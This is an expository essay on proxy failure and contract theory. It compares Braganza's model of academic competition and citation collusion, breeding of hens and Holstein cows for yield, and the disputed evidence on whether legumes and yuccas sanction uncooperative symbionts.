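The labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model have no goals, so nothing inside the model resists the decline. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, used incentive theory to add that resistance. Braganza describes the preprint as adapting "an economic principal-agent multitasking model". The published version, Braganza (2022), *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, lists the borrowed parts: the two dimensions of proxy and goal, the angle between them, agents who maximise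 their own utility, and a cost of effort that rises with the square of effort. The idea that agents may care about the goal for its own sake also came from the multitask literature.

Two further parts come from elsewhere. Agents compete for rank, so the value of a score depends on everyone else's scores. They also inherit their working habits from successful predecessors, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

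Each agent has a *practice angle*, θ, which is 0° for someone whose work serves only the proxy. The goal lies at an angle γ from the proxy. An agent who puts in effort *e* produces

proxy = *e* cos θ

goal = *e* cos(γ − θ).

The agent's utility is

*v* × goal + *R*(proxy − threshold) − *e*²/*t*,

where *v* is how much the agent values contributing to the goal and *t* is talent. The threshold separates winners from losers. The intensity of competition, *c*, is the share of agents who lose, so at *c* = 0.9 only the top tenth win. The function *R* comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, and makes falling short by a given amount weigh 2.25 times as much as exceeding the threshold by the same amount.

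A typical simulation has 100 agents, and each period runs as follows:

1. In random order, the agents look at everyone's current proxy scores. Each considers eleven possible changes in effort, from −10 to +10, and picks the best.
2. The program ranks the agents again. Each loser leaves the profession with a small probability, usually 0.1.
3. A randomly chosen winner provides a successor for each vacancy. The successor inherits the winner's practice angle, with a random change of about 2°, but not the winner's talent.

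In the short run of 100 periods, with γ at 45° and agents who do not care about the goal, output of both proxy and goal peaks under moderate competition, at a *c* of about 0.6. Weaker competition motivates agents less, while stronger competition makes many give up. Those who give up tend to have goal-oriented habits, and some are very talented. If γ is 90°, proxy output still peaks near 0.6, but goal output peaks under much weaker competition, so a minister who judged the system by its proxy would make it far too competitive.

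Braganza also ran the model for 10,000 periods with agents who care about the goal (*v* = 1). Practices drifted towards the proxy but stopped before reaching it, at about the same angle whatever the level of competition. Competition affected only how fast they got there. The best *c* fell to about 0.2. Braganza calls this state *lock-in*, because the system stays as it is although everyone in it values the goal and knows how little they contribute to it.

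### Why selection goes further than choice

A simplified version of the model makes the stopping point easy to calculate. Suppose that each unit of the proxy simply earns the agent *b*, with no threshold. The agent's best effort is then

*e* = (*t*/2)(*b* cos θ + *v* cos(γ − θ)).

With *b* = *v* = 1, *t* = 10 and γ = 45°, the results are:

| Practice angle θ | Effort | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
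| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Selection favours 11.25°, the habit that produces the most proxy. An agent at 0° produces more proxy per unit of effort but finds the work less worthwhile and does less of it. Braganza gives the same reason for the stopping point in the full model.

An agent who could choose both the angle and the effort would pick 22.5°, where utility is highest. This matches the keystroke model's solution for someone with separate rewards for the proxy and the goal itself. In the simplified version, selection always settles at half the angle the agent would choose. The full simulations come close to this result, with the equilibrium angle roughly doubling when Braganza let agents choose their own practices.

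So selection can produce a different outcome from the one a calculating agent would choose, even when the proxy, the goal and the agents' values are the same in both cases. In this example, an economist who treated scientists' habits as free choices would expect a goal output of 8.5, but selection would produce 7.5. The outcomes differ because an agent takes its own satisfaction into account when choosing, while selection favors that satisfaction only as far as it raises the proxy.

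Nobody has measured γ or *v* for any real scientific field, so the model cannot yet predict how bad the habits there will become. Braganza points out that the model reproduces several findings from experiments on contests, such as discouragement among people far behind. But these patterns come from the rank competition and appear even with selection switched off, so they are weak evidence about whether proxy and goal diverge.

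### A loss that nobody is trying to avoid

John and colleagues were unsure what a formal version of their theory would look like, but one of them had already published a model developed from economists' incentive models and meant to apply to science, medicine, education, politics and markets. The verbal theory therefore already had some mathematics behind it, at least for human institutions.

However, no principal acts in this model. The 2018 preprint treats society as the principal, but society makes no decisions in the model, and the 2022 article states that the model needs no action by a principal. The goal is whatever society has agreed the system is for, and only an outside observer adds up the system's total output. The agents care about their own contributions and their own rank. A *c* of 0.2 is best by the observer's standard, but nobody in the model sets *c*. If a national funder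 could set it, for instance by deciding what share of applicants to support, the funder would become a principal in the ordinary sense and could follow contract theory's advice.

Braganza argues that the problem is worse in academia than in firms, because nothing like bankruptcy removes a whole academic system with bad measures. This is plausible, though countries compete for scientists, and firms can survive for a long time with bad measures.

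A more serious limitation is that γ stays fixed. Braganza describes how past winners shape the criteria for the next generation, since successful scientists largely decide what counts as good science, but the simulation leaves this out. Smaldino and McElreath also fix the credit for each kind of publication in advance. Both models explain how scientists change under a given metric, but not how a metric emerges from the decisions of many people.

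### When several parties gain from the same number

The biologist Milind Watve believes that academia has gone beyond the kinds of proxy failure that John and colleagues describe. In *Proxy failure in academia*, a commentary on their article, Watve (2024) argues that journals and researchers depend on each other, because journals want citations to raise their prestige and researchers want papers in prestigious journals. Reviewers may press authors to cite the reviewers' own work, and authors may agree in order to get published. Universities and funders benefit as well, because counting takes less work than reading a candidate's research, so all of these groups have a reason to keep the metric.

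Outsiders can profit too. Watve has commercial publishers in mind, but a cruder example is the sale of citations. Richardson (2025) found an advertisement that offered 100 citations on Google Scholar for 300 US dollars. It linked to the profile of an apparent client whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024.

Contract theory's models of collusion cover part of this. In the classic version, by Jean Tirole, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the agent can bribe the supervisor to hide what the supervisor sees. A reviewer who trades a favourable report for citations fits this model well, with the journal's editor as the principal.

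The multitask model can also show why such deals make gaming worse. Suppose an author can add *z* needless citations to their own earlier papers in the same journal, and the time and embarrassment involved reduce the author's payoff by *z*²/2. Each citation is worth 1 to the author and 1 to the journal. An author acting alone stops at *z* = 1. If the journal can reward the author in return, the two behave like a single agent who earns 2 per citation, so the author adds citations up to *z* = 2, and the loss from time and embarrassment rises from 0.5 to 2.

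Much of what Watve describes involves no deal, though. Authors and journals can each respond to their own rewards and still strengthen each other's. Braganza mentions that both may gain from sensational papers, and suggests that linked competitions amplify gaming when their measures miss the same things but may limit it when they don't. This idea has not yet been formalized. The usual solution in collusion models also requires a principal who loses from the deal and can change the contract to make it unprofitable. A university that likes cheap evaluation, and rises in the rankings when its staff collect citations, has little reason to change the contract.

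Watve finally claims that the proxy can replace the goal altogether. A firm's owners can check their profits and correct a misleading sales target, but a university has no independent way to check scientific progress, so it may take publications and grants for progress itself. Watve's main example is research on type 2 diabetes, which in Watve's view has brought papers and awards but no success in preventing or curing the disease. A short commentary cannot establish such a sweeping verdict on a large field. If Watve is right about the general point, a formal theory has a problem even before it considers collusion, because nobody can calculate the angle between goal and proxy without some independent account of the goal.

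## Hens and dairy cows bred for yield: selection without a strategist

In animal breeding, unlike in science as a whole, someone sets the reward rule. A breeding company chooses which hens and bulls will have offspring, and it has a fairly clear idea of what it wants from them. The animals decide nothing, since a hen cannot learn that the company counts eggs and could not respond if it did. Only the frequency of each gene changes from one generation to the next.

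### Good layers in bad company

Commercial hens usually share cages, where they peck each other, sometimes to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment to breed hens that could live together. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed the daughters of one cock in each cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to the cage's performance. Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

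Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The average hen survived 169 days of the year at first and 348 at the end. At the original laying rate, longer survival alone would have raised the egg count from 91 to about 181.

These figures compare hens from different years, and the unselected control hens lived one to a cage. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports a better comparison, of three stocks kept at the same time in the same kinds of cages. The first was Muir's group-selected line. The second was an unselected control line from the same commercial stock. The third was the commercial line itself, after breeders had spent about 20 more years selecting hens for their output in single cages.

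In single cages the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by Muir's line and then the control. In cages of 12, Muir's line laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89 per cent of the commercial hens in these cages had died, compared with 54 per cent of the control hens and 20 per cent of Muir's. Two decades of selecting good individual layers had apparently made the hens more dangerous to each other, though the commercial line may also have changed in other ways over that time. The conditions were also harsh. The hens had intact beaks and full light, whereas egg producers trim beaks and dim the lights to reduce pecking.

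The commercial breeders had measured hens that lived alone, so no hen could have improved its record by attacking a neighbour, and the records could not show the harm a hen might do to cage-mates. A popular version of the story, in ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual*, says that Muir first bred from the most productive hen in each cage and got a strain of bullies that laid well by pecking their cage-mates into submission. Muir's own papers describe no such line of hens.

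### The breeder's equation

Suppose a hen has two heritable traits, its own laying and its effect on each cage-mate's laying. In a cage of four, each hen affects three others, so average output depends on the first trait plus three times the second. The goal vector is *f* = (1, 3). Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the general rule that the weight on the second trait is the number of cage-mates.

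The *multivariate breeder's equation* predicts how the average traits, *z*, change in one generation:

Δ*z* = *G*β.

Here β lists the selection pressure on each trait, which is how much an animal's relative number of offspring rises with one more unit of that trait when the others stay the same. *G* is a square table whose diagonal holds the genetic variance of each trait, or how much the animals differ in it because of their genes. The other entries are genetic covariances between pairs of traits, which are negative when genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

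Let *G* have 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, and let the breeder select only on a hen's own laying, so that β = (1, 0). Then

change in own laying = 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1

change in effect on each cage-mate = −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.5

change in the goal = 1 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5.

The breeder records one unit of progress, while the cages produce less than before. With three cage-mates and equal variances, this happens whenever the genetic correlation between a hen's own yield and her effect on each cage-mate's yield is below −1/3. With a correlation of −0.2, the same selection would raise the cage's output by 0.4 units.

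Breeders can estimate such correlations from the records of related animals. For survival time in cages with cannibalism, Ellen and colleagues list estimates between −0.83 and −0.37 for crossbred hens and no clear correlation for purebred ones. They predicted that selecting the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated hens would raise survival by 9.7 days per generation in the purebred hens and lower it by 8.1 days in the crossbred ones. The verbal theory of proxy failure cannot be used to predict that the same proxy will help in one population and harm in another, depending on a correlation that can be estimated in advance.

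### Changing what the record measures

The breeder can avoid the loss by changing the proxy. The breeder can keep recording individual hens but house half-sisters together. Half-sisters have a relatedness of 0.25, so a hen with genes for pecking tends to live among other peckers, which lowers its own egg count. Its record then also reflects a quarter of its effect on three cage-mates, and the proxy vector changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.75). The breeder can also record the output of the whole cage, as Muir did. Each hen contributes its own laying and its effect on three others to that total, so the proxy vector is (1, 3), the same as the goal.

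| What the breeder selects on | Proxy vector | Change in own laying | Change in effect on each cage-mate | Change in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output, unrelated cage-mates | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Own output, half-sisters as cage-mates | (1, 0.75) | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| Output of the whole cage | (1, 3) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

The signs matter more than the sizes, because the third row assumes more total selection pressure. A cage's output is also a noisy measure of any one hen in it. Housing families together reduces this problem, because the hens in a cage are then genetically similar.

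Experiments with Japanese quail in groups of 16 support the calculation. In one, Muir selected one line for the birds' direct genetic effect on their own weight, and a second line for that effect combined with their genetic effect on the weight of their groupmates. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that the second line gained about half a gram per hatch over 23 rounds of selection. The first gained nothing, and more of its birds died. In a later experiment, the researchers used the same selection procedure on two sets of quail and varied only which birds shared a cage. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* reports a gain of 1.30 grams per round where relatives lived together and 0.13 grams where the groups were random.

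### Hazel's index

Breeders have had a method for weighting several traits since long before economists wrote multitask models. The method in Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, requires the economic value of each trait, its heritability (the share of its variation that is due to genes), and the correlations between traits, both genetic and observed. The breeder then gives each animal a single score, a weighted sum of its measured traits. If *P* is the table of variances and covariances of the traits as measured, the best weights *w* solve

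*Pw* = *Gf*.

Suppose a breeder could measure both of the hens' traits directly, and that chance and upbringing add as much variation to each trait as genes do. *P* has 2 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, and the best weights are about 0.07 for a hen's own laying and 1.27 for the other trait. Her own laying is part of the goal, but it gets almost no weight in the score because selecting for it would bring back the pecking. An employer who weights two noisy keystroke counters faces much the same problem.

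### Milk and fertility in Holstein cows

Dairy cows give milk only after calving, so a farmer wants cows that conceive again without much delay. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report that the yearly milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79 per cent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days.

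Farming changed a great deal in those 40 years, but the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd since 1964 alongside one selected for milk, and managed both the same way. Milk yield and fertility followed the national trends in the selected herd and stayed the same in the unselected herd. This is strong evidence that selection caused the decline in fertility, even though nobody was trying to breed less fertile cows.

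The failure was milder in dairy cows than in hens. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* gives a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and the number of days a cow takes to conceive. If we measure both traits in genetic standard deviations, selection on milk alone therefore lowers fertility by about 0.35 units for each unit it adds to milk yield. This reduces the herd's total value only if a unit of fertility is worth more than about 2.9 times as much as a unit of milk, so milk yield was probably a crude but not harmful proxy for a good cow.

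Breeders can also improve both traits despite a negative correlation. In the same units, a pressure of 1 on each trait raises both by 0.65. A pressure of 1 on milk and 0.35 on fertility raises milk by 0.88 and keeps fertility constant.

American breeders have since done something like this. According to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, the national index focused on production until 1994, fertility stopped falling in 2000, and the genetic trends for milk and fertility are now both favourable. But the dates don't quite fit the explanation that changing the index reversed the decline, because the official genetic evaluation of fertility began only in 2003, and a bull chosen for fertility that year would have had no milking daughters until a few years later.

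Other changes must therefore have started the recovery. Breeders had begun to select for longevity, which favours fertile cows because farmers tend to get rid of cows that fail to conceive. Farmers also adopted programmes that time insemination with hormones. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that pregnancy rates have risen more than the cows' genetic merit, so better management accounts for part of the gain. Genes still matter, since on farms that treated all their cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility conceived 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

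Progress was slow partly because fertility is hard to select for. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for the main American measure, so a single cow's record is very weak evidence about its genes. According to UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era*, DNA tests have increased the reliability of fertility predictions by about 50 per cent.

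### The same algebra as an employee's effort

In the keystroke model, effort on one task does not make the other harder. More generally, the cost of effort can be *a*·*Ca*/2, where *C* is a square table whose off-diagonal entries show how much the tasks interfere. The agent makes *b*(*g*·*a*) − *a*·*Ca*/2 as large as possible and stops where *bg* = *Ca*. The agent's response is therefore

*a* = *b* *C*⁻¹*g*.

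A breeder who selects with strength *b* on a proxy with vector *g* puts a pressure of β = *bg* on the traits, so the response of the herd or flock is

Δ*z* = *b* *Gg*.

*G* and *C*⁻¹ play the same role, and a negative genetic covariance is the breeder's version of effort substitution. If *C* has 4/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 off it, its inverse equals the hens' *G*. A teacher with these costs who receives a bonus of 1 on the first task does one unit more of that task and half a unit less of the second than without a bonus. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, *s* is then 0.5, and *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂ = 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, the same number as the change in the hens' goal.

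The measure of distortion carries over too. With *G* in place, the angle between proxy and goal is given by

cos θ = *f*·*Gg* / √((*f*·*Gf*)(*g*·*Gg*)),

which breeders know as the genetic correlation between the selection criterion and the goal. For hens selected on their own output among unrelated cage-mates it is −0.19, an angle of about 101 degrees. Someone who ignored *G* and compared (1, 0) with (1, 3) directly would get 72 degrees, and would wrongly conclude that the proxy was of some use.

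The match between these formulas does not mean that hens weigh costs. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) already covers part of the match. It compares the covariance matrix in evolution with the inverse Hessian in Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding a maximum. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply a function curves. Frank argues that in both cases the result maximises improvement minus a cost for the distance moved. The agent's *C* is the Hessian of the cost of effort, so one line of algebra extends the comparison to contracts.

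Researchers can also measure *C* in people, much as breeders measure *G* in animals. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used an app to record how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. They offered randomly chosen payments for changing particular habits and estimated from the responses how costly each habit was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. They then built formulas that allowed for these costs when predicting traits such as income from phone use. When participants knew how a formula worked and could earn money by fooling it, the accuracy of ordinary formulas fell by 23 per cent on average, while the accuracy of the new ones fell by about 8 per cent.

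### Where the match ends

One commentator, Bartlett, objected that choosing an action differs from selecting a trait. John and colleagues answered that they had claimed only a "functional equivalence" between the two. The shared algebra gives that phrase a precise meaning, but only for the response to a given proxy. Much of the rest of contract theory has no counterpart in breeding.

The keystroke model has a best incentive strength because the cost of effort, which the employer has to cover, grows with *b*². The change in a breeder's goal is *b*(*f*·*Gg*), which is proportional to *b*. The breeder should therefore select as hard as possible if *f*·*Gg* is positive and not at all if it is negative. Real breeders limit selection for other reasons, including inbreeding, which Ellen and colleagues warn can increase quickly when breeders choose whole families.

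A typist can also turn down a bad job, so the employer has to compensate the typist for anything unpleasant about it. Hens cannot refuse, and their suffering affects the company's accounts only through lost eggs. Beak trimming reduces that loss but is itself painful. A proxy can therefore look acceptable to the principal while harming the agents, which the standard contract model rules out by requiring the agent's consent.

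Animals also have no foresight, so a breeder can change the index every year without any cow trying to anticipate it. The lender who wanted to under-use credit scores, by contrast, needed borrowers to believe its promise to do so. The effects of selection last, however. The Kenyan schools' results returned to normal in the year after the prizes ended, but breeders have to select in the other direction to restore a herd's fertility, because ceasing to select for milk is not enough.

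Finally, selection changes *G*. When breeders select for two traits at once, gene variants that improve both soon become universal and no longer contribute to *G*. Variants that improve one trait at the expense of the other continue to contribute for longer, so the correlation between the traits tends to become more negative and the distortion grows. In the Holsteins, Ma and colleagues estimate that 40 years of selection affected about 40 per cent of the genome. Muir and colleagues cite such changes as one reason the best index is hard to build, and they suspect that errors in the estimated covariances kept the first quail experiment from achieving its predicted gains. The breeder's equation is therefore most reliable over a few generations, after which breeders need new estimates. The multitask model assumes that *C* is fixed, but it may change too, since a teacher who practises test preparation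 presumably gets better at it.

### Whether agents need to be clever

The commentator Moldoveanu blames proxy failure on agents who are more sophisticated than their regulators. In Moldoveanu's example, a salesperson earns a commission of 10 per cent on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the second million and 20 per cent on the rest. Someone who sells $4 million in a year earns $400,000 by spreading the sales evenly across the quarters and $650,000 by closing them all in one. The employer can close this loophole, but Moldoveanu expects the salesperson to find another. Employers hire people because they are better at the task, and they notice more and think faster about it than whoever wrote the rule.

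The case of the hens supports John and colleagues' reply that agents need no sophistication for a proxy to fail. The proxy failed even though the breeders understood genetics and the egg business and the hens understood neither. The regulator's ignorance of the consequences is enough. This half of Moldoveanu's argument still holds, since a breeder who had known *f*, *g* and *G* could have predicted the harm.

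An agent's sophistication affects how fast a proxy fails and how long a repair lasts. The salesperson can exploit the commission scheme within a year and invent new tricks when the employer changes it. Selection took decades to make Holsteins noticeably less fertile, and it can only work with genetic differences that already exist or arise by mutation. In Muir's experiment with whole cages, most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and the hens did not try to get around the measure. Moldoveanu's suggestion of hiring former agents to supervise current ones makes sense for a sales team but cannot be applied to hens.

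Even when no one is trying to game a repaired proxy, selection can still improve the score without improving the underlying trait. American breeders select for fertility using the daughter pregnancy rate, which depends on how soon a bull's daughters conceive after calving. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists several ways for a cow to score well, including resuming ovulation early and needing fewer inseminations. But on farms where staff watch for signs of heat, a cow that shows them conspicuously is also likely to be inseminated sooner, even if it conceives no more easily than the others.

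## Legumes and their root bacteria: contract theory tested in biology

Peas, beans and soybeans get much of their nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria enter the roots, which grow small lumps, or *nodules*, around them. There the bacteria *fix* nitrogen (turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use), and the plant feeds them carbon compounds from photosynthesis. Biologists call an exchange that benefits both species a *mutualism*. In contract theory's terms, the larger partner, or *host*, is the principal, and the smaller one, or *symbiont*, is the agent. Natural selection shaped both the plant's reward rule, which is how it feeds its nodules, and the bacteria's tendency to fix nitrogen, whereas a breeding company designs its reward rule.

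Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why strains that fix little could spread. Plants pick up their rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them, so the bacteria's descendants need not depend on the plant's descendants. A plant also usually hosts several strains, mostly in separate nodules, so a strain that fixes nothing can live off a plant that gets its nitrogen from other strains. Suppose ten strains share a plant equally and the plant feeds every nodule the same. A strain that fixes a little more nitrogen uses all the extra energy itself but gets only a tenth of any extra food, like a member of a ten-person partnership.

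### Nodules in argon

In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) tested whether soybeans feed all their nodules alike. They stopped normally cooperative rhizobia from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which contains no nitrogen gas. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to individual nodules. A whole plant without nitrogen grows poorly, so its bacteria might suffer however the plant feeds its nodules. With only half the roots in argon, the other half can still supply the plant with nitrogen, so a difference between the halves suggests that the plant treats its nodules differently.

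The treatment reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about 50 per cent. The oxygen supply also appeared to fall, so soybeans may limit the bacteria by letting less oxygen into unproductive nodules. The bacteria in the experiment had not shirked. The soybeans seem to respond to how much nitrogen they receive, whatever the reason for a shortfall, much as a firm that pays by results also penalises workers for bad luck.

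### Punishment or good housekeeping

Kiers and colleagues called this response a sanction against cheats. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues accepted that unproductive symbionts do badly but doubted that hosts had evolved to punish them. They used the economic theory of employment contracts to turn two existing ideas into testable hypotheses. Under *host sanctions*, hosts have evolved to punish cheats even though punishing them is costly. Under *partner fidelity feedback*, hosts invest wherever investment pays, so they would react to a cheat as they react to infertile soil, and a symbiont that helps its host benefits automatically from the host's good health.

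Suppose that a plant gives up 3 units of growth to feed a nodule and gains 5 from the nitrogen a good nodule supplies. If a nodule fixes no nitrogen, the plant saves 3 units immediately by cutting off its food, so feedback explains the response. A nodule with slightly lazy bacteria brings in 4. The plant would lose 1 unit by cutting it off, and could benefit only if this made lazy bacteria rarer in future. But the surviving bacteria return to the soil, where neighbouring plants would share the benefit. Punishing slightly lazy bacteria would therefore require something like commitment, because the plant would have to follow a rule that it would do better to break.

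Weyl and colleagues modelled how hosts and symbionts evolve together and found that hosts are unlikely to evolve punishment from scratch if it reduces their own fitness. Glen Weyl, the economist on the team, told the Harvard Gazette in *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) that every model of sanctions he built conflicted with the biology. He valued economic theory mainly because its precision makes it easy to refute, rather than because it is often right.

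### Fertile soil and wounded flowers

Both hypotheses predict that cheats do badly, so the argon experiment cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when a symbiont's behaviour does not correspond to the host's losses.

| Situation | If hosts punish cheats | If hosts invest where it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria fix nothing | Plant shuts down the nodule | Plant shuts down the nodule |
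| Bacteria fix well, but the soil is rich in nitrogen | Plant keeps the nodule | Plant shuts down the nodule |
| A moth lays many eggs without damaging the flower | Plant drops the flower | Plant keeps the flower |
| Something other than a moth damages the flower | Plant keeps the flower | Plant drops the flower |

In the numerical example, readily available soil nitrogen might reduce the value of a good nodule from 5 to 2. A plant that invests according to returns would then shut the nodule down, even though its bacteria are working just as well as before. In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl and colleagues call it essential to their argument that legumes shut down nodules when they can get nitrogen more easily elsewhere.

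The rows about moths refer to yuccas, desert plants that only yucca moths pollinate. The moths lay eggs in the flowers, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. Yuccas drop flowers that contain too many eggs or too little pollen, which kills the eggs. Weyl and colleagues disagreed with biologists' tendency to see this as punishment, and Denim and Tweed's *What keeps mutualists honest* (2010), a blog post by a biologist who studies yuccas, explains why. The trigger is damage to the ovules, which become seeds, and a moth usually causes some when it pushes its egg-laying tube into the flower. When experimenters wounded flowers by hand, without adding eggs, the plants dropped significantly more of them, even with only 4 to 8 per cent of the ovules injured.

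The same post describes a similar case in acacia trees, which feed and house ants that defend them against insects. The trees shed branches that have lost many leaves, so ants that defend a branch poorly can lose their homes. But trees without ants also shed damaged branches.

Weyl and colleagues concluded that the published data on both legumes and yuccas fit feedback rather than sanctions. The yucca evidence is good on what triggers the response but weaker on how it evolved. Selection by moths might have made an old response to injury more sensitive, and testing this would require comparing yuccas with related plants that have no such moths. The soil evidence also leaves the response's evolution uncertain. A plant that shuts down good nodules in rich soil might still have evolved an especially harsh response to bad ones, just as an employer who dismisses slackers may also lay off good workers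 when a cheaper supplier appears.

### What the defenders of sanctions replied

In 2011, Toby Kiers and three other biologists objected that many hosts have several symbionts, that Weyl and colleagues had misdescribed the biology of legumes, and that sanctions need not be costly punishment. They saw sanctions as an efficient way for a host to distribute resources, with harm to poor partners as a side effect. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) likewise describe the lower fitness of uncooperative symbionts as a by-product of a host sending resources to the tissues that benefit it most.

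Weyl and colleagues replied that this is what they mean by feedback. They reserve "sanction" for a response that punishes cheats and relies on commitment. They also replied that a plant with several symbionts can treat each root, shoot or flower separately, which the principal-agent model allows. Much of the dispute was therefore about the meaning of "sanction". Both sides agreed that hosts' responses help to keep symbionts cooperative, and neither needed to assume that a plant gives up growth to punish bacteria.

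Weyl and colleagues also pointed out that the argon experiment assumes soybeans cannot sense nitrogen gas. If they can, they might have been reacting to the strange air instead of to the bacteria's failure. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, also used argon, but they added tests with mutant bacteria that cannot fix nitrogen even in ordinary air, and they gave some plants plenty of nitrogen fertiliser. They report that the plant responds to cheats by both shutting down the functions that support the symbiosis and activating defences. Active defence looks more like punishment than cutting supplies does, but plants also defend themselves against harmful microbes, so this could be another general-purpose response.

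The sensitivity of the legume's response matters more for the bacteria than what biologists call it. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, explain that a strain only slightly worse than its rivals could gain by putting the saved resources into its own reproduction, unless sanctions detect small differences. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, found that legumes do respond in proportion to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. But *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential of infecting rhizobia* (2026) notes that studies have focused on strains that differ widely, by about 50 per cent in earlier work on peas. A strain with a much smaller shortfall might escape sanctions.

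Cheats can also share a nodule with cooperators. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* describes legumes that researchers infected with both a normal strain and a mutant of it that could not fix nitrogen. About 40 per cent of the nodules contained both, and inside these the mutants outcompeted the normal bacteria. The plant then faces Holmström's partnership problem within a single nodule, because cutting off the whole nodule punishes the cooperators as well as the mutants.

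Theorists still disagree on whether feedback is enough. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model* (2025) finds that feedback alone can keep a plant and a root fungus cooperating, but it pairs one plant with one fungus, so the fungus has no other symbionts whose work it could exploit. *Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism* models the exchange as bargaining between a plant and its nodules. In this model, less cooperative strains always have an advantage in the population as a whole, even if sanctions work on each plant. A plant can also do worse with two strains to choose from than with either alone.

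### Demands that only good partners can meet

Legumes are better at penalizing nodules that contain bad bacteria than at keeping those bacteria out. Closely related good and bad strains often form nodules at the same rate. Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues (2011), in *Let the Right One In*, asked how a host could attract only good symbionts if it cannot tell them apart and they send no signal of their quality. Their answer is *screening*, an idea from the economics of hidden types, in which the uninformed party sets a demand that only agents of the right type find worth meeting.

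Their main example is the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ whose light is thought to hide the squid's shadow from predators below. Glowing uses about 20 per cent of a bacterium's energy, and mutants that do not glow grow faster in the laboratory, yet biologists find only glowing strains in the squid. The reason seems to be that the light organ can produce toxic forms of oxygen, which kill dark bacteria. Glowing protects bacteria because the reaction that makes light uses up the oxygen needed to produce these toxins. Mutants that cannot glow normally are three to four times worse at colonising the squid.

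In Archetti and colleagues' simplest game, half of the bacteria are good and half are bad. A bacterium gets 0.8 from living freely and 1 from living in an undemanding host. A demanding host lowers that payoff by 0.1 for good bacteria, which still gain by entering, and by 0.8 for bad ones, which do better to stay away. The host gets 1 from a good bacterium, 0.4 from a bad one and 0.8 from living alone, minus 0.05 if it makes the demand.

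An undemanding host lets all bacteria in and averages 0.7, while a demanding host averages 0.85. If the demanding host dropped its demand while bad bacteria were still staying away, it would get 0.9, but bad bacteria would then gain by entering, and its average would fall to 0.7. Screening therefore works only if the host sets the demand first and keeps it in place, just as the lender must keep its promise to under-use credit scores. The chemistry of the squid's light organ provides this commitment without any promise, though selection could still weaken it over many generations.

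The model also shows how much effort a host should demand. Suppose that a host gains 4 per unit of effort *e* and gives a reward *w*. A good symbiont gets *w* − *e*², a bad one gets *w* − 2*e*², and either gets 1 by living alone. If the host wants only good symbionts, it should demand *e* = 2 and give *w* = 5, which leaves it with 3. A bad symbiont would get −3, so it stays away. If bad symbionts are still better than none, the host can add an easier task, with *e* = 0.67 and *w* = 1.89. But good symbionts would then prefer the easy task unless the host raised their reward to 5.44. Economists call the extra 0.44 an *informational rent*, which the principal, here the host, has to give because it can't tell good symbionts from bad ones.

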